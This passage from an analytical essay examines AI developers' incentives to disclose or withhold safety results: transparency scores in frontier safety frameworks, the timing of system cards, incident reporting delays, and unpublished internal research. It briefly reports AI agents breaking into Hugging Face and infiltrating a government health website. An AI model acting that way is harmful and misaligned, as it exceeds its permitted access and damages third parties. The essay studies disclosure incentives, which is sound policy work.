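Companies also make promises in their safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of these documents against 65 criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, while scores for transparency about test results ranged from 0% to 77%.

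| Company | Transparency score | What its framework promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 77% | Summaries for the public and staff, and information for governments and its board. It would notify an authority if a model needed stronger protections than its existing standard |
| OpenAI | 64% | Public information relevant to major releases, but no promise to alert outsiders if a model reached its highest danger level |
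| Microsoft | 64% | Public information about a model's capabilities and limitations |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | An aim to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a material risk to public safety, but no promise to publish results |

Because these promises are conditional, a government that hears nothing from Google DeepMind can't tell whether the model stayed below the critical level or crossed it but posed a risk the company judged immaterial. In the models by Dye and by Jung and Kwon, this kind of uncertainty allows a manager to hide bad news.

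A developer that might later find a severe problem also has a reason to avoid a firm promise now. But promises could be vague simply because the field is young and nobody knows what future tests will measure. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores may be natural at this stage. Still, inexperience can't easily explain why a company leaves out a promise that a competitor has already made. A company that copied its competitors' strongest promise on each criterion would have scored 54% overall, three times the median.

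All 12 companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The theory of selective disclosure predicts this, since a company that can block reports can choose to publish only the good ones. Companies could justify removing trade secrets or instructions for misusing a model from a report, but these concerns don't justify a general power to block it.

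The scores measure what companies have promised to do, so a company with a low score may publish more than its framework requires. The scores can also become outdated. Anthropic's 77% describes a policy that the company rewrote in February 2026, and Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened companies' commitments without a clear justification.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that only 4 of 13 companies had both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Under perfect unravelling, where every company with results discloses them, the other nine would have had no results, but some may have reported later or kept their results private. Testing and reporting cost money, so a company that publishes no system card isn't necessarily hiding bad results.

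A count of published system cards would also need to record their dates, because a card released a month after launch can still help customers but may come too late to help a rival.

System cards are now weaker evidence that developers disclose voluntarily, because a large developer that publishes its results at release may be complying with California's law rather than responding to suspicious customers. Information that a developer includes beyond the legal minimum is better evidence of its incentives.

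### Delays after an incident

The break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of how long information about an unreleased model can take to become public. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August, 37 days after that finding. It had already acknowledged its agents' role, so the delay applies to the details, which another developer would need to prevent a similar attack.

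On this account, OpenAI was silent between the attack and 20 July because it didn't know it was involved. Hugging Face, the victim, had made the attack public before OpenAI found out. The case fits the models in which outsiders can't distinguish a developer that has no information from one that is withholding it. It also shows how another party can make it harder for a developer to stay silent, since after Hugging Face's announcement OpenAI had to expect that investigators might eventually trace the attack to its agents.

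The five weeks that followed have an innocent explanation. An investigation takes time, an early account might be wrong, and describing a weakness before repairing it may be dangerous. None of these reasons would have prevented OpenAI from privately sending other developers a short warning in July, but the public dates don't show whether it did.

After another incident, in which an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website, Australia's government called the company's disclosure inadequate, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. In November, an official review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time, including for models that behave in unintended ways. It also recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.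 Piper Alderman notes that the government's plan didn't address limits on how officials could use what companies report, although such limits could make companies more willing to report early.

These incidents are probably more visible than ordinary test results, because a hacked company has its own reasons to complain. If a test produces a worrying result but harms nobody, only the team that ran it may know.

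### Research that stays inside the company

Some evidence about withheld information comes from employees. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, who wrote in July 2025, after working at OpenAI, that the company had not published most of its safety work. But Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on catastrophic risks was published. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback in several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to those risks. A former policy researcher said that work describing a problem was much harder to publish if it didn't offer a solution.

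These accounts can all be true, since teams differ and French-Owen was talking about a broader range of work than Gao. They are also a poor sample, because unhappy former employees may be more eager to talk and current employees may be more careful about what they say.

The essay also cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had grown more reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make Google's Gemini models look bad. Two researchers at Anthropic described considerable freedom to publish, but said that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

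The sharing game predicts that developers will be reluctant to share in these cases because sharing both helps rivals and embarrasses the developer. Publishing a problem without a solution is difficult because it embarrasses the company that admits it, but other developers may most need to hear about unsolved problems, because they might be able to solve them.

The essay suggests that time pressure and the effort of writing good papers probably explain most unpublished safety work. Other possible reasons for not publishing are that some findings could help attackers, that others could help developers build more powerful models, and that models trained on papers about bad AI behaviour might learn to imitate it. Most of this evidence concerns research in general, so it is only a rough guide to what companies do with the results of a particular pre-release test.

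Research on self-driving cars rules out one of these alternative explanations. In a study quoted at length in *On closed-door AI safety research*, Sandhaus and colleagues (April 2025) interviewed people in the industry about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage rather than something to share for the public good. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution would be the first to reach the market. Some also worried that the way a company collected and labelled its data would reveal how its software worked.

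A record of a car crash can't help anyone make a weapon or get past a chatbot's safeguards, so if companies still guard such records, competition can be enough to keep safety information secret. The last worry also matches the problem that a test result can reveal more than the danger it describes. Privacy and the risk of lawsuits could also play a part, and interviews can't measure how much each reason matters.

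The comparison with self-driving car companies probably exaggerates AI developers' motive to withhold safety knowledge. A self-driving car company must show that its car is safe before putting it on the road, so it needs safety knowledge to sell at all. AI developers face no such general test, and may lose less by sharing what they know about safety. But they may also gain less from finding safety problems.

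### What the public record cannot reveal

If three developers found eight, ten and 40 severe flaws and each disclosed eight, they would look equally frank in their system cards, although the third had withheld 32. The first might have found only eight because it barely looked, so a developer that discloses everything isn't necessarily the safest.

An evaluator with access to internal records could estimate the share of results that a company discloses. If the evaluator picked 50 results at random from a very large set and the company had disclosed ten of them, its overall disclosure rate would probably be between about 10% and 34%. To learn why the company withheld results, the evaluator would need to look at which ones it withheld.

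| Main reason for silence | What the withheld results would probably look like |
|---|---|
| Misuse risk | Dangerous in detail, but known to a government agency or another trusted recipient |
| Lack of time | Minor, with good and bad results missing about equally often |
| Embarrassment | Mostly bad, especially if the developer has no repair |
| Competition | Useful to rivals or revealing about who is ahead, whether good or bad |

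The misuse row is the easiest to check. A developer that worries only about attackers has no reason to hide a jailbreak from a government agency that can keep it secret. If the developer told nobody, misuse can't be its only reason for withholding the result. The other rows are harder to separate, since a result can be both embarrassing and useful to a rival. Nobody can learn from internal records what a company would have found in a test it chose not to run.
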